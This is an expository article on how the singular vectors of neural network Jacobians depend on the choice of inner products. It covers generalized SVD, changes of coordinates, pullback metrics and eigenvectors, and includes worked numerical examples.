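# Singular vectors of neural network Jacobians and their dependence on the choice of metric

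## The Jacobian of a network and its singular value decomposition

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of its first derivatives at a given point. It describes how a small change in the network's input, or in some intermediate quantity, changes a later quantity. The singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks directions of change by how strongly the Jacobian amplifies them. Researchers often interpret the highest-ranked directions, called the leading singular vectors, as the changes that matter most to the network, and use them to edit generated images or shift the behaviour of language models. The ranking depends on how the size of a change is measured in both the earlier and the later quantity. Most work uses Euclidean length for both, usually without comment, and a different choice can give different directions.

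### Networks as chains of maps

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its first layer computes a new list from the input, and each later layer computes a list from the previous layer's, so f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x))). The lists between the input and the output are the network's activations. An image generator usually starts from a list of random numbers called a latent code, and the set of all such codes is the latent space. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

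A researcher can treat any segment of this chain as a function with its own Jacobian. For example, diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. Many of them contain a U-Net, a network with a narrow middle, and the activations at that bottleneck form a space called h-space. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon et al., 2023) studies the map from the noisy image to h-space, while *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) studies the map from h-space to the noise that the network predicts. The right singular vectors of the first map's Jacobian are therefore directions in image space, while those of the second are directions in h-space.

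### The Jacobian as a local approximation

For a function of one number, the derivative is the slope of the graph, and f(x + u) is close to f(x) + f′(x)u when u is small. A function with several inputs and outputs has one slope for each pair of an input and an output. The Jacobian J is the matrix of these slopes, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The approximation keeps its form, f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + Ju, and as *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) notes, its error grows with distance from x.

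The rest of this section uses the example f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂, x₁ + x₂²) at the point (1, 1), where f equals (2, 2) and J has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After a step of u = (0.1, 0.1), f equals (2.31, 2.31), and the linear approximation gives (2.3, 2.3). After a step ten times as long, f equals (6, 6), but the approximation gives only (5, 5). J depends on the starting point, so anything derived from it, including its singular vectors, applies only at that point unless it is averaged over many points.

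### Singular vectors as the result of a search

The first right singular vector of J, v₁, is the direction of small input change that J amplifies most. Doubling an input change u doubles Ju, so directions are compared using unit vectors, which have length one, and v₁ is the unit vector v for which Jv is longest. The length of Jv₁ is the first singular value, σ₁, and its direction is the first left singular vector, u₁. The second right singular vector, v₂, is found the same way among the unit vectors orthogonal (at right angles) to v₁, and Jv₂ gives σ₂ and u₂. Each later vector must be orthogonal to all the previous ones, and the process continues until no directions remain.

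In the example, J stretches vectors most along the direction (1, 1), in which both inputs rise together. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), so σ₁ = 3. The only perpendicular direction in the plane is (1, −1), which J sends to itself, so σ₂ = 1. J stretches all other directions by factors between 1 and 3.

The output directions u₁ and u₂ are also orthogonal. If Jv₁ and Jv₂ were not at right angles, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would lengthen Jv₁ to first order while keeping the input at length one, so v₁ would not be the unit input that J stretches most. Collecting the vectors and singular values into matrices gives the usual formula J = U S V^T, where the columns of V are the right singular vectors, the columns of U are the left ones, and S has the singular values on its diagonal. J turns a circle of unit inputs into an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's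 half-axes. A singular vector and its negative are equally good, and when two singular values are equal, the search determines only the plane that the two vectors span.

Papers on neural networks often state the definition this way. Park and colleagues look for the unit vector that moves the activations in h-space most, then for the unit vector orthogonal to it that moves them most. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines the "most expanding" direction as the unit vector v that maximizes the length of Jv. These definitions require a way to measure length among the inputs ("unit"), angles among the inputs ("orthogonal") and length among the outputs ("most"), none of which the table of slopes provides.

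### Inner products and changes of coordinates

Lengths and angles come from an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The most familiar inner product is the dot product u^T v, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. With this product, the length of v is the square root of v^T v, and two vectors are orthogonal when their product is zero. Every inner product has the form u^T G v, where the matrix G is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that every nonzero vector has positive length. The dot product is the case in which G is the identity matrix. A metric assigns an inner product to every point of a space, and this inner product may vary from point to point.

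A change of coordinates relabels the points of a space without moving them. Suppose the two inputs in the example are the positions of two sliders on a machine, both in metres, and someone starts recording the first in centimetres. The machine is the same, but one unit of the first input is now a centimetre of movement instead of a metre. The entries in the first column of J are therefore divided by 100, and the rows become (0.02, 1) and (0.01, 2).

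Repeating the search with the dot product on the new numbers gives a different top singular vector, close to (0.008, 1), which moves the second slider by a metre and the first by less than a tenth of a millimetre. With both sliders in metres, the top singular vector moved them equally. The old singular vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are also no longer orthogonal. In the new units they become (100, 1) and (100, −1), and the angle between them, computed with the dot product, is about one degree. These changes occur because only one input was rescaled. Converting both sliders to centimetres would have left the directions unchanged and only reduced the singular values, to 0.03 and 0.01.

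It is also avoidable. A person who remembers that the first number is in centimetres can carry the old notion of length along, by using the matrix G with 0.0001 and 1 on its diagonal. Under this rule (100, 1) has the same length that (1, 1) had in metres, and the search returns (100, 1), the original direction under its new label. So a change of units is harmless if the inner product changes with it, and the direction depends on which inner product one started from. (The next section gives the general formula, with one inner product for the inputs and another for the outputs.)

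In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) set out the full conversion rules for the space of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same rules apply to activations. They point out that a metric is always present, but researchers often assume it is the identity without saying so, omit it from the notation, and then fail to account for it when the coordinates change.

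### Why researchers compute these vectors, and how

Many researchers compute singular vectors to find directions in which to change a network's input or activations. Haas and colleagues look for the changes in h-space that most alter the predicted image, and add them to the activations to edit a picture, for instance to open or close the eyes of a face. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *JIVE*, perturb the starting noise of an image generator along its leading directions so that repeated runs of one prompt give more varied pictures. With language models the aim is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, take such vectors from the map between an earlier layer and a later one. Others measure sensitivity. Krishna and colleagues study models that repeatedly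 update an internal state, and use the largest singular value to find how much a small disturbance of that state could grow in one step.

The Jacobian is normally too large to write down. FLUX.1-schnell, the image generator that Zhang and colleagues use, represents a 512 × 512 pixel image as a code of 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so a Jacobian from one such code to another has more than four billion entries. Two operations make it possible to work with the Jacobian without writing it out.

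The Jacobian-vector product, Jv, is the output change that a given input change v causes. It can be approximated with only two runs of the network, one at x and one at x + εv for some small ε, by dividing the difference between the outputs by ε. Automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives alongside the network's own arithmetic, can give the exact value. The vector-Jacobian product, J^T w, describes how a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights w, responds to each input. A single backward pass through the network computes it, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training.

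Chaining the two gives J^T J v, and repeating the chain gives power iteration. Zhang and colleagues explain that any starting vector is a mixture of the right singular vectors, and each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ². After a few rounds, the component with the largest singular value dominates. In the slider example with both inputs in metres, the start (1, 0) contains equal amounts of v₁ and v₂. One round turns it into (5, 4), a second into (41, 40) and a third into (365, 364), which is nearly in the direction (1, 1). The program rescales the vector to length one after each round. Convergence is slower when the top two singular values are close together.

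Subspace iteration, also called block power iteration, finds several singular vectors at once by applying the same rounds to several starting vectors. It makes the vectors orthogonal again after each round, because otherwise they would all converge towards v₁. Haas and colleagues and Park and colleagues both give versions of the algorithm. On FLUX.1-schnell, Zhang and colleagues found that computing Jv by finite differences took about twice as long as one ordinary run of the network, and computing J^T J v took a little over four times as long. Park and colleagues needed three to four minutes on one graphics card for 50 singular vectors, and about ten seconds for three.

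The dot product is easy to overlook in this procedure because nobody explicitly chooses it. The program uses it to rescale vectors to length one, to make them orthogonal, and to get from one round to the next. A backward pass returns sensitivities, measured in output per metre or per centimetre of each input. Power iteration then uses those numbers as a displacement, measured in metres or centimetres of each input. Converting a sensitivity into a displacement requires an inner product, and copying the numbers unchanged amounts to setting G to the identity. The same code, run on the sliders in mixed units, would return the direction that leaves the first slider almost still.

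Slider movements can all be measured in metres, but noisy images and layers of activations have no such obvious unit of length. Park and colleagues write that they do not know the inner product of the space of noisy images, and that the space is certainly not Euclidean. They measure a change there by the change it causes in h-space (the pullback metric), but they still search over unit vectors, which their code keeps orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. The residual stream raises a similar problem. In theory its individual coordinates should have no special significance, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that in trained models they do. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. The coordinates may therefore carry some trace of how the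 network was trained, but that is not enough reason to measure length by them. It is unclear whether the directions the search returns are a property of the network or of the coordinates used to describe it.

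## How the singular vectors depend on two inner products

The singular vectors of the Jacobian J depend on an inner product for the inputs, G_in, and another for the outputs, G_out. If the formulas include both, we can work out how the singular vectors change with each and which facts about J hold for any choice of inner products.

### The search with both inner products written out

A small input change v has squared length v^T G_in v. It causes the output change Jv, whose squared length is v^T J^T G_out J v. The first right singular vector is therefore the solution to this problem:

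maximize v^T J^T G_out J v subject to v^T G_in v = 1.

At the maximum, moving v slightly without changing its length cannot lengthen the output to first order. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, this happens only where the gradients of the two expressions, 2J^T G_out J v and 2G_in v, are parallel. That gives

J^T G_out J v = σ² G_in v.

Multiplying both sides by v^T leaves the squared output length on the left and only the multiplier on the right, so the multiplier is σ². A vector that solves an equation like this, with a symmetric matrix on each side, is called a generalized eigenvector.

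Solutions with different singular values are orthogonal under G_in. To see this, take two such solutions vᵢ and vⱼ and compute vᵢ^T J^T G_out J vⱼ. The equation for vⱼ gives σⱼ² vᵢ^T G_in vⱼ, and the equation for vᵢ gives σᵢ² vᵢ^T G_in vⱼ. Since σᵢ and σⱼ differ, these are equal only if vᵢ^T G_in vⱼ is zero. Then vᵢ^T J^T G_out J vⱼ is also zero, so the output changes Jvᵢ and Jvⱼ are orthogonal under G_out.

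When G_in and G_out are both the identity, the equation reduces to J^T J v = σ² v, which is the ordinary SVD. Any other case becomes an ordinary SVD after a substitution. Let G_in^(1/2) be the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is G_in, and let w = G_in^(1/2) v. Then v^T G_in v equals w^T w, and the length of the output change is the ordinary length of Mw, where

M = G_out^(1/2) J G_in^(-1/2).

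The ordinary singular values of M are the singular values of J under the two inner products. Multiplying M's right singular vectors by G_in^(-1/2) gives the vᵢ, and multiplying its left singular vectors by G_out^(-1/2) gives the uᵢ. These vectors still satisfy Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, but the decomposition J = U S V^T becomes J = U S V^T G_in.

This decomposition is an established tool in scientific computing. Saibaba, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders (2020), in *Randomized Algorithms for Generalized Singular Value Decomposition with Application to Sensitivity Analysis*, credit it to Charles Van Loan. (Van Loan also introduced a different decomposition, of a pair of matrices, that is also called the "generalized SVD".) In their paper, the inputs and outputs are functions, such as rock properties across an underground region, which a computer stores as values on a mesh. A dot product of these values would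 give more weight to places where the mesh is finer, so they use matrices that encode the inner products of the underlying functions.

Power iteration needs only a small change, with each round now computing G_in^(-1) J^T G_out J v. G_out turns the output change into weights for the backward pass, and G_in^(-1) converts the resulting sensitivities into a displacement. Saibaba and colleagues propose a subspace iteration that makes its vectors orthogonal under the appropriate inner product at each half-round. It multiplies by G_out and solves linear systems in G_in, but needs no matrix square roots. They advise against forming J^T G_out J explicitly, because that can lose accuracy in the smallest singular values.

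### What a change of coordinates does

Suppose someone relabels the inputs as x' = Ax and the outputs as y' = By, where A and B are invertible matrices. An input change v becomes v' = Av, and the output change Jv becomes BJv. The new Jacobian has to send the first to the second, so

J' = B J A^(-1).

The new inner product has to give Av the length that v had, which means (Av)^T G_in' (Av) = v^T G_in v for every v. Hence

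G_in' = A^(-T) G_in A^(-1) and G_out' = B^(-T) G_out B^(-1),

where A^(-T) is the transpose of the inverse. These are the conversion rules that Kristiadi and colleagues give for weights, applied here to both ends of the map.

If the inner products follow these rules, the singular values stay the same and the singular vectors are the old ones expressed in the new coordinates. In the product J'^T G_out' J' the factors of B cancel, leaving A^(-T) J^T G_out J A^(-1). Applying this to v' = Av gives A^(-T) J^T G_out J v. By the equation for v, that equals σ² A^(-T) G_in v, which is σ² G_in' v'. So v' solves the new equation with the same σ. The left singular vectors become u' = Bu, since J'v' = BJv = σBu.

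The outcome is different if someone uses the dot product in both coordinate systems. In the new coordinates the equation is then J'^T J' v' = σ² v'. Translated back with v' = Av, it reads

J^T (B^T B) J v = σ² (A^T A) v.

Using the dot product after relabelling is therefore the same as using G_in = A^T A and G_out = B^T B before it. If A and B are rotations or reflections, A^T A and B^T B are the identity, so the two searches agree for every J. A uniform change of scale, such as recording both sliders in centimetres, affects only the singular values. Other relabellings generally change the directions, but the searches can still agree for a particular J, such as a diagonal J when A and B only rescale coordinates and preserve the ranking of the singular values.

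The equation's eigenvalues stay the same under relabelling because it compares two inner products on the same space, and a relabelling changes both matrices in the same way. (The pullback metric, J^T G_out J, is an inner product in the full sense only if J sends no nonzero change to zero.) The eigenvalues of either matrix alone are not preserved. Kristiadi and colleagues show the same effect for the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of a network's loss. At a minimum, the determinant of H changes with the coordinates of the weights, but the determinant and eigenvalues of G^(-1)H do not.

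The second inner product can also come from another network. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare two networks that receive the same inputs by solving Gv = λG'v, where G and G' are the networks' pullback metrics. They prove that the values of λ do not depend on the input coordinates. The comparison doesn't require choosing an input metric, but both pullback metrics still use the dot product on the hidden layers. They prove that rotating the hidden layers leaves the comparison unchanged, but stretching one hidden layer along some of its axes would generally change the result.

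The way a function is written can also determine the inner products used for its SVD. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (2025) describes a network of the form f(x) = g_y^(-1)(A g_x(x)), where g_x and g_y are invertible and A is a matrix. The transpose and SVD of f are relative to the inner products that g_x and g_y induce, where the inner product of two vectors is the dot product of their images under the map. The input singular vectors of f are g_x^(-1)(vᵢ), where the vᵢ are the input singular vectors of A. But replacing g_x with C g_x and A with A C^(-1), for any invertible matrix C, leaves f unchanged. The SVD of A C^(-1) generally differs from that of A, so the singular vectors of f depend on the chosen factorization as well as on f itself.

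### A worked example

Let J have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the first output is the sum of the two inputs and the second output is the second input. With the dot product on both the input and output spaces, J^T J has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its larger eigenvalue is 2.618, so σ₁ is 1.618, and the top right singular vector is about (0.53, 0.85).

We now rescale only the first input. Multiplying it by 10, so that A = diag(10, 1), divides the first column of J by 10, and dividing it by 10 multiplies that column by 10. The table shows the results of the ordinary SVD in each case, converted back to the original coordinates. Vectors are rounded, and only their directions matter.

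| First input coordinate | Rows of J' | Top vector in the new coordinates | Translated back | σ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (0.53, 0.85) | (0.53, 0.85) | 1.62 |
| Multiplied by 10 | (0.1, 1), (0, 1) | (0.05, 1) | (0.005, 1) | 1.42 |
| Divided by 10 | (10, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.01) | 10.05 |

The function is the same under both rescalings, but one gives a singular vector almost entirely along the second input and the other gives one almost entirely along the first. In the original coordinates, the two vectors are about 89 degrees apart.

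Multiplying the first coordinate by c makes the top singular direction (1, t) in the original coordinates, where c² = t(1 + t)/(1 + 2t). This expression increases steadily from zero to infinity as t does, so every direction in which both inputs increase is the top direction for exactly one choice of units. For example, (1, 1) is the top direction when c is about 0.82.

The transformed metric recovers the original singular vector. For A = diag(10, 1), the rule gives G_in' = diag(0.01, 1). The equation J'^T J' v' = σ² G_in' v' has the solution v' = (5.26, 0.85) with σ² = 2.618, and both sides equal about (0.138, 2.227). Dividing the first entry of v' by 10 gives the original (0.53, 0.85). Power iteration with the factor G_in'^(-1) also converges to this direction. Starting from (1, 0), it produces (1, 0.1), (2, 0.3) and (5, 0.8), which in the original coordinates are the directions (1, 1),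 (2, 3) and (5, 8).

Saibaba and colleagues bound how much the singular values can change with the inner products. Each singular value lies between its ordinary value divided by √(‖G_out^(-1)‖ ‖G_in‖) and its ordinary value multiplied by √(‖G_out‖ ‖G_in^(-1)‖), where ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 is equivalent to setting G_in = diag(100, 1), which gives bounds on σ₁ of 0.16 and 1.62. Dividing it by 10 gives bounds of 1.62 and 16.2. The values in the table fall within these ranges, which widen as the inner products get further from the identity.

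Rescaling the outputs also changes the right singular vectors, even when the inputs are not rescaled. Multiplying the first output by 10 changes the top vector from (0.53, 0.85) to about (0.71, 0.71), and multiplying the second output by 10 changes it to about (0.01, 1). As one output's weight grows relative to the other's, the top vector approaches the input direction that changes that output most. This is the direction of the corresponding row of J, which is (1, 1) for the first output and (0, 1) for the second.

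The same thing happens in a much larger problem in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (Zahm, Constantine and colleagues, 2018). Zahm and colleagues simulated diffusion through a square of uneven material, with 3,252 inputs that set the diffusion coefficient in each cell of a mesh. The outputs were the solution's values at two points, one towards the top left and the other towards the bottom right. They averaged J^T G_out J over random inputs and used the inverse covariance of the inputs as the input metric. With equal output weights, the two points were equally important in the leading directions. When they gave the squared change at the top-left point ten times the weight, the leading directions showed many more patterns around that point. They treat the weights as expressing which output matters more for the purpose of the simulation, which cannot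 be determined from the derivatives.

### How much freedom the choice leaves

The two-input example changed only the units of individual coordinates, but we have far more freedom if we can choose any inner products on the input and output spaces. Suppose J is injective, meaning that Jv = 0 only when v = 0. Then for any basis v₁, …, vₙ of the input space, orthogonal or not, and any positive numbers σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, we can choose inner products that make those vectors the right singular vectors of J and those numbers its singular values.

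The proof constructs the two inner products. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors vᵢ, and let G_in = V^(-T) V^(-1). Then V^T G_in V is the identity, so the vᵢ are orthonormal under G_in. Let uᵢ = Jvᵢ/σᵢ. These output vectors are linearly independent because J is injective. If there are more outputs than inputs, we extend them to a basis of the output space. Let U be the matrix whose columns are this basis, and let G_out = U^(-T) U^(-1), which makes the uᵢ orthonormal. Since Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, J sends an orthonormal input basis to orthogonal outputs of lengths σᵢ, as an SVD requires.

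Suppose we want the Jacobian J with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) to have right singular vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), with singular values 5 and 2. The construction gives G_in with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and G_out with rows (25, −50) and (−50, 104). Under G_in, the two vectors are orthogonal and have length one. J sends them to (1, 0) and (2, 1), which are orthogonal under G_out and have lengths 5 and 2.

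So without some restriction on the inner products, the ranking of directions and the gaps between singular values give no information about an injective J. Nobody chooses inner products this way in practice, and the result is not evidence that ordinary choices are as bad as the worst ones. But the information in a singular vector does depend on having a reason for the inner products. The next section discusses some candidates.

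If J is not injective, its null space (the input changes that it sends to zero) limits the choice of singular vectors, because those changes have singular value zero under every inner product. The construction still works for any basis that includes a basis of the null space, with positive singular values assigned to the remaining vectors. Any direction outside the null space can therefore be the first singular vector.

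Fixing one of the two inner products removes part of this freedom:

- With G_in fixed and G_out free, the right singular vectors must be orthogonal under G_in. For an injective J, every basis that is orthonormal under G_in remains possible, with any positive singular values. If J has a null space, the right singular vectors with positive singular values must also be orthogonal to it under G_in.
- With G_out fixed and G_in free, the output changes Jvᵢ must be orthogonal under G_out. For an injective J, every set of n input directions that meets this condition remains possible, again with any positive singular values. The construction scales each vᵢ so that its output has length σᵢ, then chooses G_in to give all the vᵢ length one.

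If J is injective, changing either inner product alone can make any chosen input direction the first right singular vector. In the example, J stretches (0.85, −0.53) least when both spaces use the dot product. One could keep the dot product on the inputs and choose an output inner product under which J stretches that direction more than (0.53, 0.85).

When a function has a single output, its Jacobian J has the largest null space possible for a nonzero J. J is then one row, g^T, and its only right singular vector with a positive singular value has the direction G_in^(-1) g. This direction does not depend on the output metric, but it can change greatly with the input metric, as Marceau-Caron and Ollivier (2016) point out for training by gradient descent in *Practical Riemannian Neural Networks*. As the inner product varies, the points that one gradient step can reach fill the whole half-space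 of directions along which the function rises. They add that the step size must have the unit of a weight squared, because it converts a sensitivity into a displacement.

Some research questions already specify an inner product. *Neural Fields Encode Adaptation Geometry* (Sinha and Druga, 2026) studies small networks that each represent one image by mapping a pixel's position to its brightness. It examines how the image responds to changes in the weights, and scores the adaptation of a network to a new image by the remaining error plus a penalty on the squared Euclidean length of the weight change. The penalty sets the input metric, up to scale. The matrix J G_in^(-1) J^T then determines how small this sum can be for a given image change. If the output inner product is the dot product, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the left singular vectors.

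In one setting with handwritten digits, this linear model ranked starting networks by how hard they were to fit in nearly the same order as actual fitting did (a rank correlation of 0.955). Swapping in another network's matrix for each network reduced the correlation to 0.770. The actual fitting included the same Euclidean penalty, so the result supports the linear approximation but doesn't show whether Euclidean length is the right measure for weights. Sinha and Druga list the dependence on this metric and on how the network is parameterized among their limitations.

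### What needs no inner product

Some properties of J hold under every choice of inner products and, once translated, in every coordinate system:

- The rank, which is the number of independent output changes that J can produce. Multiplying J by invertible matrices on either side leaves it unchanged.
- The null space. If Jv = 0, then J'(Av) = BJv = 0, so the same physical changes have no first-order effect.
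- The image, meaning the set of output changes that some input change can cause.
- The pairing of a gradient with a displacement. If g lists the sensitivities of one output quantity, then g^T v is its first-order change when the input moves by v. Under x' = Ax, the gradient becomes A^(-T) g and the displacement becomes Av, and the A's cancel in the product.

The pairing is enough to determine which of two given displacements raises a score more. Finding the displacement of a given size that raises the score most also requires a notion of size. Similarly, the network determines the effect of adding a particular vector to an image or an activation, but whether that vector is the most effective one of its length also depends on the input metric.

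When the input and output spaces are separate and their bases can be changed independently, only the dimensions and rank of J stay the same under every change of basis. For any J of rank r, suitable invertible matrices A and B, one for each space, turn it into a matrix with r ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Two Jacobians with the same dimensions and rank therefore differ only by a choice of bases, unless an inner product or other structure restricts that choice.

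Two of these properties, the rank and the null space, are less useful in practice than they appear. A trained network's Jacobian rarely has singular values that are exactly zero, so researchers usually count those above some threshold and call the count an effective rank. They may also treat directions with very small singular values as having no effect on the output. Both the effective rank and the choice of these directions depend on the inner products, because the singular values do. The directions orthogonal to the null space also depend on G_in, even though the null space does not.

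### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

When J maps a space to itself, it can also have eigenvectors, which satisfy Jv = λv, an equation that involves no lengths or angles. If the same change of coordinates applies at both ends, then B = A and J' = A J A^(-1), so J'(Av) = AJv = λAv. Av is the same eigenvector in the new coordinates, and λ is unchanged. The trace and determinant of J are the sum and product of its eigenvalues, so they don't depend on the coordinates either.

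Eigenvectors require a rule that identifies output changes with input changes, rather than an inner product. Without such a rule, it is meaningless to say that Jv points in the same direction as v when v is a change in one quantity and Jv is a change in another. Two spaces do not acquire this rule just by having the same number of coordinates. For example, if two hidden layers have equal width, reordering the neurons of the later layer and the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. This permutes the rows of J but not the columns, which generally changes the eigenvectors. The ordinary singular values stay the same because a permutation preserves the dot product.

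The two-input example has the same problem if its inputs and outputs are different quantities. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has only one eigenvector direction, (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying the first input by 10 and leaving the outputs alone gives rows (0.1, 1) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 0.1 and 1 and a second eigenvector direction, (1, 0.9). Multiplying both the first input and the first output by 10 instead gives rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), whose only eigenvector direction is again (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1.

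An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, has a natural identification between its input and output spaces because both consist of images. For this reason, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, use the eigenvalues of its Jacobian, and call the analysis "fundamentally different" from an SVD. They compare the loop from image to code and back with the loop from code to image and back. When the reconstruction is perfect, the nonzero eigenvalues of the first loop's Jacobian equal the eigenvalues of the second's. They can therefore study a map on a 784-pixel image through a matrix with at most 19 rows. Singular values don't allow this, because they generally change when two matrices are multiplied in the opposite order.

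Each block of a residual network computes y + f(y), which makes sense only if y and f(y) belong to the same space. The addition therefore identifies the block's input space with its output space. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) analyses the stability of such networks by counting the singular values of Jacobians that exceed 1, and notes that eigenvalues are an alternative when the Jacobian is square. The eigenvalues' meaning depends more on this identification than on the Jacobian being square. The singular values still need an inner product, and the paper uses the dot product.

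The number of singular values above 1 can change with the units even when the input and output use the same ones. Take a map from a space to itself whose Jacobian has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Its largest singular value is about 10, and the other is below 1. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 in both the input and output changes the rows to (0.5, 0.1) and (0, 0.5). The largest singular value is then about 0.55, so neither exceeds 1. Both eigenvalues are 0.5 in either system, so every disturbance eventually dies out if the same linear map acts repeatedly. Singular values describe the growth in a single step, which can be large or small depending on how one measures the disturbance.

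When the input and output spaces are identified, left singular vectors can also be compared with right ones. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) differentiate a network's trained weights with respect to its initial weights, so both spaces are the same weight space. They find a large group of singular values extremely close to 1, for which the left and right singular vectors nearly coincide. For those directions, Jv is approximately v, so training preserves a small change in the initial weights almost exactly. An exact equation Jv = v would hold in any coordinates, so this part of the finding depends on the dot product only to measure how close the values are to 1 and how nearly the vectors coincide. They also report singular values orders of magnitude above 1, whose sizes depend more directly on measuring weight changes by Euclidean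 length.

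## What a pullback metric fixes and what it leaves open

Latent codes and activations have no obvious unit of length, but the outputs computed from them sometimes do. Researchers therefore often measure an input change by the output change it causes. This gives the pullback metric, g = J^T G_out J, under which an input change v has squared length v^T g v, the squared length of Jv under the output metric G_out. The pullback metric determines many lengths and distances in the input space without choosing an input metric, but it does not determine a top singular vector.

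### Lengths that survive relabelling

Relabelling the inputs with x' = Ax turns g into g' = A^(-T) g A^(-1). This is the conversion rule for inner products from the previous section, so every displacement keeps its length. Computing J'^T G_out J' in the new coordinates gives the correct g', so there is no need to keep track of the old units.

In the earlier example, J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). With the dot product on the outputs, g has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the displacement (1, 0) has length one. If we multiply the first input by 10, g' has rows (0.01, 0.1) and (0.1, 2), and the displacement becomes (10, 0), which still has length one. For a nonlinear relabelling, the same argument holds at each point, with A as the Jacobian of the relabelling at that point.

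The length of a path γ(t) with velocity γ̇ is the integral of √(γ̇^T g γ̇) over t, which adds up the lengths of many small steps. This equals the length of the path that the decoder (the network that turns latent codes into data) traces out in the output space, as Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pulling back information geometry*. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them. The angle between two input changes is the angle between the output changes they cause.

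The volume of a region is the integral of √(det g) over it, and does not depend on the coordinates. When the first input in the example is multiplied by 10, √(det g) at a point falls from 1 to 0.1, but the region becomes ten times as large in the new coordinates, so its volume stays the same. Computing ratios of volumes requires knowing the output metric only up to an overall scale.

In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model several times from scratch on gene-expression data, and the Euclidean distances between cell types in the latent space changed significantly from run to run. They prove that if two models generate exactly the same distribution of data, the map from one latent space to the other preserves every length, angle, volume and shortest path under the pullback metric. They also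 show that training can determine Euclidean distances between codes only if the decoder is forced to have zero curvature.

The proof assumes that the decoder is smooth and never maps two codes to the same output, that its Jacobian has full rank, that the latent space is compact, and that all the models produce the same set of outputs. Variational autoencoders, which the experiments use, need not satisfy the first condition, and two training runs never produce exactly the same set of outputs. The theorem also assumes a given output metric. Syrota and colleagues note that this metric is a choice and is often Euclidean.

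### Directions of zero length

If J sends a nonzero vector v to zero, then v has length zero under g, so g is degenerate. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) works out what distance means in this case. A path that follows such directions has length zero, and the network's output is constant along it. If we treat all points connected by these "null curves" as a single point, the distances between the resulting classes are ordinary distances again. Two inputs with the same output can still be in different classes if no null curve joins them.

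A classifier with more inputs than classes always has a degenerate pullback metric g. Its output probabilities sum to one, so according to *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), the rank of g is one less than the number of classes, provided the network has no bottleneck. For ten classes of 784-pixel digit images, g has rank 9, which leaves 775 independent directions of length zero at each image. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) examines particle jet classifiers with a two-dimensional latent space. With two classes, one dimension is always redundant. With three, g has full rank almost everywhere, but its determinant vanishes along a line, where any quantity that uses the inverse of g needs care.

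Some null directions are a deliberate result of training. Some image encoders are trained with a small extra network on top, called a projection head, whose output is supposed to stay the same when someone crops or recolours the image. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) proves that if the head's output does stay the same to first order, its pullback metric is singular along the directions in which those changes move the encoder's output.

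Null directions do not depend on the coordinates or on the output metric, but the other eigenvectors of a degenerate g do. *Estimating Dataset Dimension via Singular Metrics under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x and y. Its matrix g has eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 0 and eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 4 + 18(x + y)⁴. If we multiply x by 10, the null direction becomes (10, −1), which is the same displacement as before. The other eigenvector becomes (0.1, 1), which is (0.01, 1) in the original coordinates rather than (1, 1). The vector (1, 1) was an eigenvector only because it is perpendicular to the null direction under the dot product in the original coordinates.

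Inverting a degenerate g introduces the same dependence. Natural gradient descent, a training method, computes each change in the weights by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the inverse of a pullback metric. In a network with more weights than necessary, that inverse does not exist, and the usual substitute is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, whose definition uses the Euclidean inner product on the weights. The resulting change in the weights depends on the coordinates used for them, but van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) prove in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* that the resulting change in the model is the same under any smooth invertible change of those coordinates.

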